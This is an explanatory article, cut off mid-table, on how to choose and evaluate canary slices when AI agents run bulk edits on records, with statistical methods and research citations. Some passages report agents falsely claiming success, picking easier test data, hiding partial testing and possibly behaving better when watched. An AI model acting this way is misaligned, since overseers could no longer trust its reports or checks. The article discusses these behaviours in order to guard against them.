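# Choosing canary slices for bulk operations run by AI agents

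## What a canary slice is and what it has to show

A canary slice is the small group of items that an AI agent changes first in a bulk operation, so that people can check the result before the agent continues. An AI agent here is a language model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. A bulk operation is one instruction that the agent carries out on many items, such as customer records, files, code repositories or the recipients of a mailing. The remainder is every item the agent has not yet acted on when someone judges the slice. If the slice goes badly, the operation stops and the remainder is intact.

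Agents already carry out bulk operations. HubSpot's *Agent CLI*, a guide to the customer-record software company's command-line tool, suggests using an agent to reassign owners across hundreds of contacts, merge duplicates and archive stale records. Advice on starting small tends to be short. For a migration of 2,000 Python files, Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends running the agent separately on each file and refining the prompt based on what goes wrong with the first two or three before running the full set. It doesn't specify which files should come first, and those at the top of a list may have little in common with the rest.

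### Where the practice comes from

Miners took caged canaries underground because dangerous gases overcame the birds sooner than the people, and software engineers borrowed the word. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software, defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with an evaluation of the results. The part of the service that gets the new version is the canary, and the rest, which keeps the old version, is the control. If a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%, and the engineers still learn about the fault.

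*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google uses to evaluate canaries. The system compares the canary with the control and returns a pass or a fail, after which the release may roll forward, roll back or go to a human. It checks whether the canary does meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms. It also evaluates changes to data sets, so canarying is already used for more than program code.

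Both halves of Google's definition matter for agents. An agent has not run a canary if it acts on 200 items and then carries on without anyone looking at them.

### An example with 50,000 records

In a hypothetical case, a company wants an agent to fix misspelt names and badly formatted addresses in 50,000 customer records, and to merge records that belong to the same customer. The canary slice comes from the frame, which is the complete, fixed list of those records. The frame contains four groups.

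| Group | Records | Share of the frame | A mistake the agent might make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46,000 | 92% | Merges two customers with the same name |
| Foreign address format | 3,000 | 6% | Moves the postcode into the wrong field |
| Shared by several accounts | 900 | 1.8% | Corrects the record for one account and breaks it for another |
| Under legal hold | 100 | 0.2% | Changes the record at all |

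A legal hold is an order to preserve records that may become evidence in a legal dispute. A typical policy, from the American university UNC Charlotte, requires staff to immediately stop deleting or altering the electronic records concerned and to keep them in their original electronic form. The agent should therefore leave those 100 records untouched, and even an accurate correction counts as a failure.

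The slice has 200 records, or 0.4% of the frame, and the remainder has 49,800. People can check 200 records one by one. The three smaller groups supply the edge cases, which are rare kinds of items on which the operation is more likely to fail. Most real data is less tidy than this example, because a company may not know that it has these groups. For instance, the list of legal holds may be only in a lawyer's spreadsheet and not in the customer database.

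### How an agent differs from a release

Google asks that builds be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs should give the same output this week as last week. A release is therefore one fixed program handling varied requests. If the canary handles a certain kind of request correctly, there is good reason to expect the full release to do so too. There is less reason to expect this consistency from an agent that decides afresh what to do with each record, because it may treat two similar records differently, or the same record differently on a second attempt.

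In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on the same 50 professional tasks, five times each under identical settings. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed score band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks, 27% to 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail over five runs, with agents that included the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated a larger set of 87 tasks, the typical score hardly changed, but the model passed 24 tasks at least once and only 12 of those every time.

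Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found the same thing in 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently, even with the setting for random word choice at zero where the model allowed it. Many models' success rates also changed when the researchers paraphrased an instruction without changing its meaning. Neither group studied a bulk operation. Their tasks were mostly longer and harder than tidying an address, so these failures are probably rarer in record work, but there is no reason to think they never happen.

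The order of the work also matters when merging records. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a new record belonged to the same French company as a cluster of records already linked. They kept the new record fixed and varied only the number of linked records shown. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of records from other companies, most of them similarly named, when shown one linked record, and 36.8% when shown sixteen. The rate of false matches rose by 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

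In every open-weight model that Han and colleagues tested, one wrong record in a cluster also made the model more likely to accept other records from the same wrong company. The effect of cluster size did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with its full address was enough to identify a company. Where the effect does hold, the agent may do worse later than its first 200 records suggest, because the canary slice runs at the start, when clusters are small, and they are larger by the time the agent processes the rest.

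Bulk operations can also be harder to undo than software releases. *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes rollback as simply routing users back to the old version. A bad release can leave lasting damage too, but the old program is still available. A merged customer record may have no old version to return to. According to HubSpot's *Merge records*, users cannot unmerge records in the company's software. Staff can create a new contact from the old email address, but this does not restore the original record.

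A dry run, in which the agent lists what it would do to each item without changing anything, gives partial protection. HubSpot provides one for every change its tool makes. A dry run works well if the tool then applies exactly the changes in the preview. If the agent makes its decisions again instead, the changes it makes differ slightly from the ones people approved.

A release also has a control, which a bulk correction mostly lacks because untouched records don't show what the corrected data should look like. Someone has to compare each record in the slice with the right answer, and the agent's own report is a poor substitute for that check. Sediqin and colleagues re-ran the official grading on 97 tasks and confirmed that, of five agents, the most accurate reporter had falsely claimed success on 17 tasks and the least accurate on 55.

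All of this applies fully only where the agent judges each item separately, as in Anthropic's example of one run per file. HubSpot points out that an agent can instead write a script once and run it over every record, with no model reasoning through each step. Because the script is a fixed program, a canary slice of its output is much closer to an ordinary release canary. In the 50,000-record example, a script could handle most of the address formats. Deciding whether two people named J. Martin are the same customer is harder to script, and that step is also irreversible.

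### Two jobs for one slice

A canary slice should expose kinds of failure before they spread and help estimate how often the agent will fail on the rest of the operation.

Software testers have argued about a similar pair of aims for decades. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish debug testing from operational testing. A debug tester looks for defects, often by concentrating on the situations most likely to produce them. An operational tester runs the program on a mix of inputs that matches real use and waits for failures, which also yields an estimate of reliability.

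The results of the two jobs lead to different actions. Once the company knows about a kind of failure, it can clarify an instruction or add a rule that excludes some records from the operation. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives an example from record merging. A sparse record looked like a match for business locations in both Portland and Seattle, so the software chained the two links together and silently merged the locations. Seeing this once is enough to know that other sparse records could cause the same error. The failure rate helps the company decide whether to continue. If the agent will get 1% of the remaining records wrong, the company will have about 500 bad records to find and repair, and it can consider whether the operation is still worth running.

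A slice can be good at one job and bad at the other. Suppose the agent wrongly alters every record under legal hold and gets everything else right:

- 50 records from each of the four groups: the fault is obvious, but 25% of the slice fails when only 0.1% of the remainder would.
- 200 records picked by chance from the whole frame: the estimated failure rate is close to the truth, but about two times in three the slice has no held record in it and the fault stays hidden.

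Weighting each group's result by its share of the frame can correct the estimate in the first case. In the second case, no calculation helps if the slice contains no held record.

Frankl and colleagues show that the testing method that is best at finding failures may not deliver the most reliable program, because the failures it finds can be trivial ones that rarely occur in use. But they measure a bug's importance only by how much it adds to the failure rate, and they say that they leave out consequences. Consequences matter a great deal for the legal-hold records, which are 0.2% of the frame, because altering one of them could do more harm than a hundred misplaced postcodes.

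Their model also assumes, wrongly for agents, that a repeated input always gives the same result and that no result depends on earlier ones. If a program works that way, one correct result for a foreign address shows that it will always handle that address correctly. But if an agent unpredictably mangles one foreign address in five, a slice with a single foreign record will look clean four times out of five. Exposing a failure may therefore take several records of the kind it affects.

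The two jobs also conflict over time. Once a team has found a fault and rewritten the instruction, the failure rate from the slice describes the old instruction. Rabanser and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone can change how models respond, so records that came out right before the change may come out wrong after it. The team therefore needs new records to estimate the new instruction's failure rate.

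### How to draw, and from where

Choosing a canary involves two decisions, which group to pick from and how to pick from it, but discussions of canaries often treat them as one. *Canary Release*, for example, offers three strategies for deciding who sees a new version first: a random sample of users, the company's own employees, or users picked by their profile. A random sample is a way of picking, while employees are a group to pick from, so a company could take a random sample of its employees.

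The two main ways to pick a canary slice are a random draw and a stratified draw. In a random draw, items are picked purely by chance, and every item in the frame has a known probability of selection. In a stratified draw, someone sorts the items into strata, groups that share a feature thought to affect whether the agent succeeds, and then takes a set number from each, possibly at random.

A low-stakes slice consists of items on which mistakes do little harm. They may come from a test tenant (a testing account that holds no real customer's data), internal data, or real items of low value. A production slice consists of real items that are in use.

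The four common positions on canary slices are that one should draw at random, that one should stratify and include edge cases, that one should start where mistakes are cheap, and that one should start on real production items. The two choices are independent, so a supporter of random draws can side with either camp on where to start. In the running example the combinations look like this:

| | Low-stakes items | Production items |
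|---|---|---|
| **Random draw** | 200 records picked by chance from a test tenant full of invented customers | 200 records picked by chance from all 50,000 |
| **Stratified draw** | 50 invented records of each kind in a test tenant, including 50 with a mock legal hold | 50 real records from each of the four groups |

The columns are less distinct than the rows. The record of a customer who last bought something nine years ago is real, but a mistake in it would probably do little harm, so it could go in either column. A team can also use more than one cell, for instance by starting in the test tenant and then moving to real records.

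Some slices belong in neither row. Taking the first 200 lines of the file is quick, and is roughly what "the first 2-3 files" amounts to, but it selects records neither at random nor by group. If the file is sorted by creation date, the agent will start with the company's 200 oldest customer records, which may well predate its first foreign sale.

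## The case for drawing the slice at random

People who favour a random draw argue that nobody knows in advance which records an agent will get wrong, so any rule for picking records relies on a guess. A random draw from the whole sampling frame avoids this by giving every record the same 0.4% chance of landing in the slice, whether or not anyone has noticed something odd about it.

Suppose 1,000 of the customer records came from a supplier that swapped first names and surnames, and nobody at the company remembers the import. A random slice of 200 will contain about four of them, and the chance that it contains none is under 2%. A random slice of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one record of any kind that makes up 1.5% of the frame.

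A random draw also gives an honest failure rate. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026), a paper on choosing smaller data sets for machine learning, states the condition exactly. A selection method is unbiased if the average over the subset equals the average over the full data set in expectation, that is, across all the subsets the method might pick:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} f(x)\right] = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} f(t)$$

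Here T is the frame, S is the slice and f is anything measurable on a record. If f is 1 for a record the agent got wrong and 0 for the others, the average of f is the failure rate. The condition has to hold for every f, so the same slice also gives an unbiased estimate of repair time per record, or of the rate of an error the company only later thinks to count.

An unbiased estimate may not be close to the true rate. If 10 of the 200 records come out wrong, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. If none come out wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%, but there could still be nearly 750 bad records in the remainder.

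An engineer with a deadline, or an agent that gets credit for finishing, may also have a motive to choose a slice that will pass. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an experiment with The AI Scientist v2, a system that plans and runs machine-learning research. The system could choose its own test data from sets at five levels of difficulty. It chose from the easiest level 18% of the time when it saw no published scores, and 47% of the time when the task description included the best known scores. Drawing the slice at random keeps such a preference from affecting the choice, provided that nobody can secretly redraw.

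### How to make the draw

The procedure takes a few lines of code:

1. Freeze the frame. Export the list of record identifiers and store a fingerprint of the file, so that any later change to it shows.
2. Fix a seed, the one random number on which the whole draw depends.
3. For each record, compute a keyed hash from the seed and the identifier. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a long number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
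4. Sort the records by that number and take the first 200.
5. Log the seed, the script and the fingerprint.
6. Keep the slice, even if it looks awkward.

Rivest (2018), in *Consistent Sampling with Replacement*, compares the hashing step to giving every item a ticket number and drawing the lowest tickets first. The order of the original file doesn't affect the sample. A larger sample extends a smaller one, so if the team rewrites the instruction after the first slice, places 201 to 400 form a fresh random slice. Removing a record leaves the others in the same order, so if a customer in the first slice closes an account between the draw and the run, the record in place 201 moves into the slice. Rivest estimates that a laptop computes about a million such hashes per second, so hashing 50,000 records takes about a twentieth of a second.

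Election officials check machine counts by inspecting a random sample of ballots, so they have a lot of practice with draws that must be impossible to rig. Colorado generated the 20-digit seed for its 2025 audit by rolling 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Orange County in California lets members of the public roll the dice and publishes the seed in *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* so that observers can reproduce the sample. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends that officials also commit to the algorithm in advance and publish its code.

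The list of records to sample from has to be fixed before the random seed is chosen. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) explains that someone who knew the seed before the order of the ballots was fixed might arrange for the audit to select misleading ones. With customer records, someone who knew the seed early could work out which 200 would be selected, then drop the difficult ones from the export or tidy them by hand. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require counties to hash and upload their list of ballots even for a practice audit.

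When a company is cleaning up its own address data, a scheduling system can generate the seed instead of dice, as long as it does so after the export and writes the seed to a log that the project team cannot edit.

Redrawing the slice after a failure undoes the benefit of drawing it at random. Suppose the agent gets 1% of records wrong and the company will continue only if the slice has no errors. A single random slice passes 13% of the time. A team that allows itself up to five draws will get a clean slice about half the time, even though the agent and the data haven't changed.

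Even before the agent has run, redrawing a slice because it includes the company's largest client leaves that client's record with no chance of selection. The failure rate then no longer covers records like that one. If the agent must not touch a record, the team should remove it from the frame before the draw and leave it out of the whole operation.

*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) reports a similar routine for checking a language model's work. The researchers specified the sampling design and seed beforehand, shuffled the archive, and drew 800 of the 16,316 relabelled maintenance records in a single draw. They balanced the sample across categories and used it to check finished work, so it was neither a simple random sample nor a canary, but the same safeguards against a convenient choice would work for either.

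### Why the first rows are not random

If a query asks a database for 200 rows without specifying an order, the database may well return rows that it stored together because they arrived together. *LIMIT and OFFSET*, a page in the PostgreSQL database manual, warns that such a query returns an "unpredictable subset" of the rows. This means only that the user doesn't know the order, not that every row has an equal chance of being selected.

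Exported lists usually have an order, and the order tends to matter. If the list is sorted by country, the first 200 addresses may all be Australian. If it is sorted by account size, the slice consists of the 200 largest customers. Their records are probably the most complicated, and mistakes in them would probably do the most harm.

GitHub's *BatchOps*, a guide to running AI agents over many work items on the code-hosting site, includes an example in which an agent labels issues (bug reports and requests) 25 at a time. The prompt includes the instruction "List issues sorted by creation date (oldest first)". Each run skips 25 times its run number of issues, so run 1 starts with the 26th-oldest issue and each later run starts 25 places further down the list.

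GitHub keeps the order fixed for a good reason, to stop the pages from shifting between runs, and it does not present the first run as a test. A team that used the first run as a test would learn little. The agent's jobs include marking issues as stale after 90 days without an update and flagging issues that have no labels. Most of the oldest issues are probably stale, so an agent that wrongly marked every issue as stale could appear to work correctly on its first page.

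Another strategy in the same guide would make a better canary. It divides each issue's number by the number of parallel workers and assigns the issue according to the remainder. With four workers, each gets roughly every fourth issue, both old and new. If a team divided by 250 instead and picked one remainder at random, every issue would have a 1 in 250 chance of being in the canary.

Anthropic advises refining a prompt on the first two or three of 2,000 files, but in its guide Claude also writes the list of files, so the first ones are whichever Claude put at the top. That may be good enough for improving a prompt. Three files chosen at random wouldn't be much of a test either, since about half the time they would miss a fault that affects one file in five.

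### Language models as random pickers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an agent asked to "pick 200 records at random" should write code that calls a random-number generator instead of reading the list and choosing records itself.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked six models for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 200 times each in separate requests. Two hundred fair random draws would produce about 87 different numbers, each making up no more than a few per cent of the total.

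| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of its answers. The models did much better when they wrote a list of 20 values in one answer, and those lists had roughly the right proportions. But GPT-4o wrote its lists in almost the same order every time, so it was composing a plausible list rather than drawing values at random.

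In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran a larger experiment, asking 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. When they requested one number at a time, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions. When they requested all 1,000 in a single answer, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%.

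The habit seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models with this training strayed from an even spread about ten times as far as models without it. Jang and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-2, through its training and found that its sampling got worse at every stage after the first. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that large models were as predictable as small ones. GPT-5.4's wider spread suggests that newer models may do better, and none of these studies covers the models released in the autumn of 2026.

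The problem also appears when models pick from a list, which is a harder task than picking a number. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each inspected one of the servers only about once in a thousand times. An attacker who noticed this and targeted that server would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a fair patrol. The order of the options also affected the choice. When asked to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured up, but when the researchers moved up and down to the front of the list, they favoured left and right.

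An agent choosing from a long list may never reach the end. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models had to select promising materials from a pool of candidates. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the whole pool at once, it chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions. Gemma 4 31B chose from a wider range of positions, and the skew was much weaker when the models saw the candidates in small batches. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* found a simpler bias in Agent Laboratory, another automated research system. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it chose test data from a list, it took the first four sets, regardless of the list's order. Neither study asked for a random choice, but both show that a list's order can affect what an agent chooses.

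Asking the agent how it chose is no use either. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, examined cases in which two models claimed to have answered at random. The models favoured a given target in 65% to 98% of these cases, depending on the model and the test, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

Writing code is much safer, though the seed still needs attention. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python, the models called its random-number function but usually didn't set a seed. The sandbox apparently started from the same state each time, so separate runs produced the same result. Explicitly telling the models to seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro but not always for Gemini 2.5. Models that had to invent a seed repeatedly chose the same ones. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language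 Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for random strings of 16 characters. All six failed a test of uniformity, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters.

A commonly used seed such as 42 does little harm when drawing a single slice, because hashing with it still scrambles 50,000 records thoroughly. But if every operation on the same database uses 42, the same 200 customers are the canaries each time, and anyone, including the agent, can work out beforehand whose records people will check.

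Gu and colleagues also found that all but the smallest models could choose evenly when given a random number. The models are weak at producing randomness, which a script can do for them.

### Script or agent?

A good argument for letting the agent choose the slice is that it may have read all 50,000 records and could notice that some have two surnames in one field or a postcode where the telephone number should be. A random draw doesn't use that information.

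*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) gives an idea of how much an informed choice improves on a random one. The goal was to rank machine-translation systems while having people judge as few texts as possible. Methods that used automatic quality scores for the systems' translations needed 71% to 85% as many texts as random selection to reach the same result. Methods that used only the source texts needed 90% to 107%, so their advantage was small at best, and one did worse than random selection.

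An agent choosing a canary slice normally has no results to guide it, because it has not changed anything yet, though a dry run would supply some. Even then, the gain in the translation study came from fixed formulas, whereas the agent has a stake in the outcome because the slice tests its own work. It might also not disclose how it chose. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports that both research systems sometimes tested on only part of the data they were given, and that their finished papers did not always mention it.

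The two approaches are easy to combine. A script that the agent cannot edit or rerun draws the 200 records. The agent may nominate, say, 20 more that look troublesome, and people check those too but leave them out of the failure rate. This keeps the benefit of the agent's reading of the records without letting the agent exclude any from the slice.

A random draw protects the choice of records but not how the agent behaves while working on them. Election audits avoid this problem because officials draw the ballots after the machines have counted them. A canary slice is processed first, so an agent that can tell it is working on the slice might take more care than it does later. The script should therefore give the agent these 200 records in the same form as every later batch, with nothing to mark them as a test.

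### Drawing whole tenants

Sometimes it is better to draw groups of records than single records. Suppose the frame contains 1,000 pairs of duplicates. A random slice of 200 records will include about eight that have a duplicate, but it will almost never include both halves of a pair. The agent then has nothing to merge unless it uses records from the remainder. In software that many organisations share, each organisation is a tenant with its own data, and a team may prefer to change all of a tenant's records or none, so that no customer is left with a half-corrected database.

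Drawing whole tenants at random can still give an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one. Records from one tenant tend to share an address format and the habits of whoever typed them in, so if the agent fails on one, it is more likely to fail on another. Survey statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two records from the same tenant are no more alike than two from different tenants, and 1 if a tenant's records all succeed or all fail together.

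If the agent's result on a single record has variance σ², the failure rate in a slice of n independent records has variance σ²/n. When the slice consists of tenants with m records each, every record also shares a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m−1 others from its tenant. The variance then becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect. For ten tenants with 20 records each and a ρ of 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing 200 by 6.7 gives about 30, so checking these 200 records is about as informative as checking 30 independent ones. If the true failure rate is 5%, the standard error grows from 1.5 percentage points to 4.

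| Slice of 200, with ρ = 0.3 | Design effect | Equivalent independent records |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tenants, 1 record each | 1 | 200 |
| 40 tenants, 5 records each | 2.2 | 91 |
| 20 tenants, 10 records each | 3.7 | 54 |
| 10 tenants, 20 records each | 6.7 | 30 |
| 1 tenant, 200 records | 60.7 | 3 |

The value 0.3 is an illustration, and a company can estimate its own ρ from the results of earlier operations. If ρ were 0.05, ten tenants with 20 records each would be equivalent to about 100 independent records. The company can also draw smaller groups. When merging duplicates, for example, it could draw sets of lookalike records instead of whole tenants. With two records per set, the design effect is 1.3 even if ρ is 0.3.

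A sample can also be clustered without anyone noticing. PostgreSQL's *tsm_system_rows* describes a sampling command that picks whole blocks of stored rows, and warns of "clustering effects", especially when the user requests only a few rows. Someone who runs it to get 200 random customers may get several groups, each made up of people who signed up in the same week.

### The legal-hold objection

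The main objection to a random draw is that it usually misses the records under legal hold. The average slice contains 0.4 of them, and 67% of slices contain none. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would need to draw almost 1,500 records. Drawing whole tenants instead of individual records can make this worse. If the 50,000 records belonged to 2,500 tenants of equal size, and the held records filled five of those tenants, a slice of ten tenants would miss them all 98% of the time.

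Defenders of the random draw reply that the company already knows the agent must not change records under legal hold, so it should take them out of the frame and block the agent from editing them instead of relying on a canary to reveal the problem. The slice is there to find problems nobody has listed. A stratified draw has no special advantage in finding those, because nobody can set up a stratum for a kind of record they don't know about.

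This is a good reply as long as someone can identify the held records. A team that has never seen the lawyer's list can't exclude them or put them in their own stratum. Drawing a held record by chance wouldn't help much either, because a checker who doesn't know about the hold will see a corrected address and pass it.

The reply is much weaker for the 900 records that several accounts share. The company knows about these too, but it can't leave them out because the agent is supposed to correct them. A random slice contains between three and four of them on average. If the agent breaks one shared record in five, nearly half of all random slices will contain no broken shared records.

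## The case for a stratified slice that includes edge cases

People who favour a stratified draw don't want to leave the inclusion of records like the 900 shared ones to chance. They argue that agents' failures cluster in kinds of record that people can recognise beforehand, and that a slice drawn from the whole frame usually contains too few records of those kinds to judge how the agent handles them. Mistakes on rare records also tend to do more harm. A record is under legal hold, or belongs to several accounts, because more depends on it than on an ordinary one.

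### Do failures gather in recognisable kinds?

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on school mathematics problems, which were turned into templates with changeable names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each. On a template about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the number of cups of water was 1, because the model kept making a unit conversion that the problem didn't call for. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers removed random slips and left the failures even more concentrated.

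This supports only half of the argument. The failures did cluster, but nobody would have listed the fraction 2/7 as an edge case.

Some evidence from agents' work suggests that people could have listed the relevant features in advance. InfoQ (2025) describes how the home-rental company Airbnb used language models to convert its automated test files. A loop that allowed up to ten attempts per file finished 75% of the files in four hours and worked well on those of simple to medium complexity. That left about 900 files, many of which took 50 to 100 attempts. After four more days the team had converted 97% of all files, and engineers fixed the last hundred or so by hand. A script can estimate a file's complexity before an agent starts working on it.

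*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents. Maintainers accepted 84% of the documentation changes but only 55% of those meant to improve performance. The pull requests they didn't accept were larger and touched more files, though the difference was modest. Acceptance is a rough measure of whether the agent did good work, because 228 of the 600 rejected pull requests that the researchers looked at had received no meaningful human attention.

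*ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 1,244 agent failures from 347 test environments into 536 descriptions, such as planning an action without carrying it out. Some of these errors persisted when the model or the software around it changed, so a list of past failures may still be useful after an upgrade. But each description covers little more than two failures on average, so a company that sets up four strata should expect plenty of failures that don't fit any of them neatly.

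### Where strata come from

A stratum needs a feature that a script can read for every record in the frame before the run. Likely sources are:

| Kind of record | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Missing or malformed fields | Count empty fields and failed format checks |
| Unusually large or old | Sort by length, number of linked records or creation date, and take the extremes |
| Special permissions or legal status | Read the access rules, and ask the lawyers and privacy staff for their lists |
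| Past incidents | Search support tickets and records that someone once restored from a backup |
| Clusters of similar records | Group records that share a name, address or telephone number |
| Odd results in a dry run | Look for rare kinds of proposed change, and for proposals that differ between two runs |

Missing fields matter because an agent may fill them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises earlier research on recurring agent failures, which include substituting something for a missing entity instead of admitting uncertainty. An agent correcting an address might invent a postcode, which is harder to notice later than an empty field. Clusters of linked records matter because, as Han and colleagues found, models accept false matches more readily as a cluster grows.

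A dry run is the only source in the table that uses the agent's own behaviour. If nearly all its proposals change one field but 40 delete a telephone number, those 40 records make a natural stratum. Uncertainty takes more work to measure. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model answer each question in a benchmark ten times. They put the questions on which all ten answers agreed in one stratum and divided the rest into four more by how much the answers differed in meaning. They then used these strata to choose which of a stronger model's answers to grade, and needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than a random draw to reach the same precision.

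A company could do the same by having a cheap model propose changes to all 50,000 records several times. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, as gpt-oss-20b did with 2/7, its proposals will match and the method will put the record in the easiest stratum.

Liu and colleagues tried between two and eight strata and got the best results with five. Two strata mixed easy and hard questions, while eight left too few questions in each. Every record also has to belong to exactly one stratum, or the calculation below will count it twice. A foreign record under legal hold should go with the legal holds, where a mistake does more harm.

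### Four ways to divide 200 records

Proportional allocation, the obvious rule, gives each stratum the same share of the slice as it has of the frame. It would leave legal holds out of the slice, because 100 records out of 50,000 would be allotted 0.4 records, which rounds to zero.

Equal allocation gives each stratum 50 places. It suits a team that wants to know each stratum's failure rate about equally well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used it to check an AI judge, taking 15 items from each of nine models so that the check covered both strong and weak models. The paper warns that its figures describe the judge's reliability on that sample, not the judge's average reliability across everything it graded.

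Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the estimate of the overall failure rate as precise as possible. It gives more places to strata that are large and to strata whose results vary a lot:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k}$$

Here n is the size of the slice, N_h is the number of records in stratum h, n_h is the number drawn from that stratum, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the results within it. The sum runs over all the strata. If each record either passes or fails, and a share p of the stratum fails, σ_h is √(p(1−p)). This is largest when half the records fail and zero when all pass or all fail.

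The fourth rule sets a minimum for each stratum and divides the remaining places proportionally. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, used this rule and included the whole of any stratum smaller than the minimum.

| Rule | Ordinary | Foreign address | Shared | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 184 | 12 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
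| Neyman, expecting 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% to fail | 155 | 31 | 12 | 2 |
| Minimum of 15, the rest proportional | 144 | 23 | 18 | 15 |

Neyman allocation gives the legal holds only two places because 100 records can hardly change the overall rate. This happens even though the failure rate assumed in their row makes their results as variable as possible. If the company expected the agent to alter every held record, σ would be zero and the legal holds would get no places.

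The rule also needs the standard deviations, which nobody knows before the run. A team could estimate them from a small earlier slice, but *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that in experiments with two groups, this can do worse than an even split. In the paper's simple model with a pilot of 20 people, it did worse whenever one group's standard deviation was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss to treating a noisy estimate from a small pilot as the truth. A canary team could easily make the same mistake. If none of 12 foreign records failed, the estimated σ would be zero, and the next slice would contain no foreign records. Liu and colleagues guard against this by adding a constant to every estimated σ and taking at least one item from each stratum.

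The gain in precision is modest. On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that equal and proportional allocation each had about 91% of the squared error of a random draw, and their version of Neyman allocation had 84%. The ideal allocation, which used the true standard deviations, had 83%. A minimum for each stratum is therefore the best choice for most canary slices. It takes about 40 places from the ordinary records and puts enough held records in the slice that a fault affecting one in five of them would very probably show.

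### From 17 failures to a rate of 1.1%

Suppose the company rounds the minimum rule to 150, 20, 15 and 15 records, draws them at random within each stratum, and finds 17 failures. The raw failure rate is 17 out of 200, or 8.5%. That figure says little about the frame, because legal holds are 7.5% of the slice and 0.2% of the frame. To correct for this, the company multiplies each stratum's failure rate by the stratum's share of the frame and adds up the results:

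$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

N is the size of the frame and x_h is the number of failures in stratum h.

| Stratum | Drawn | Failed | Failure rate | Share of the frame | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 150 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 0 |
| Foreign address | 20 | 2 | 10% | 6% | 0.60% |
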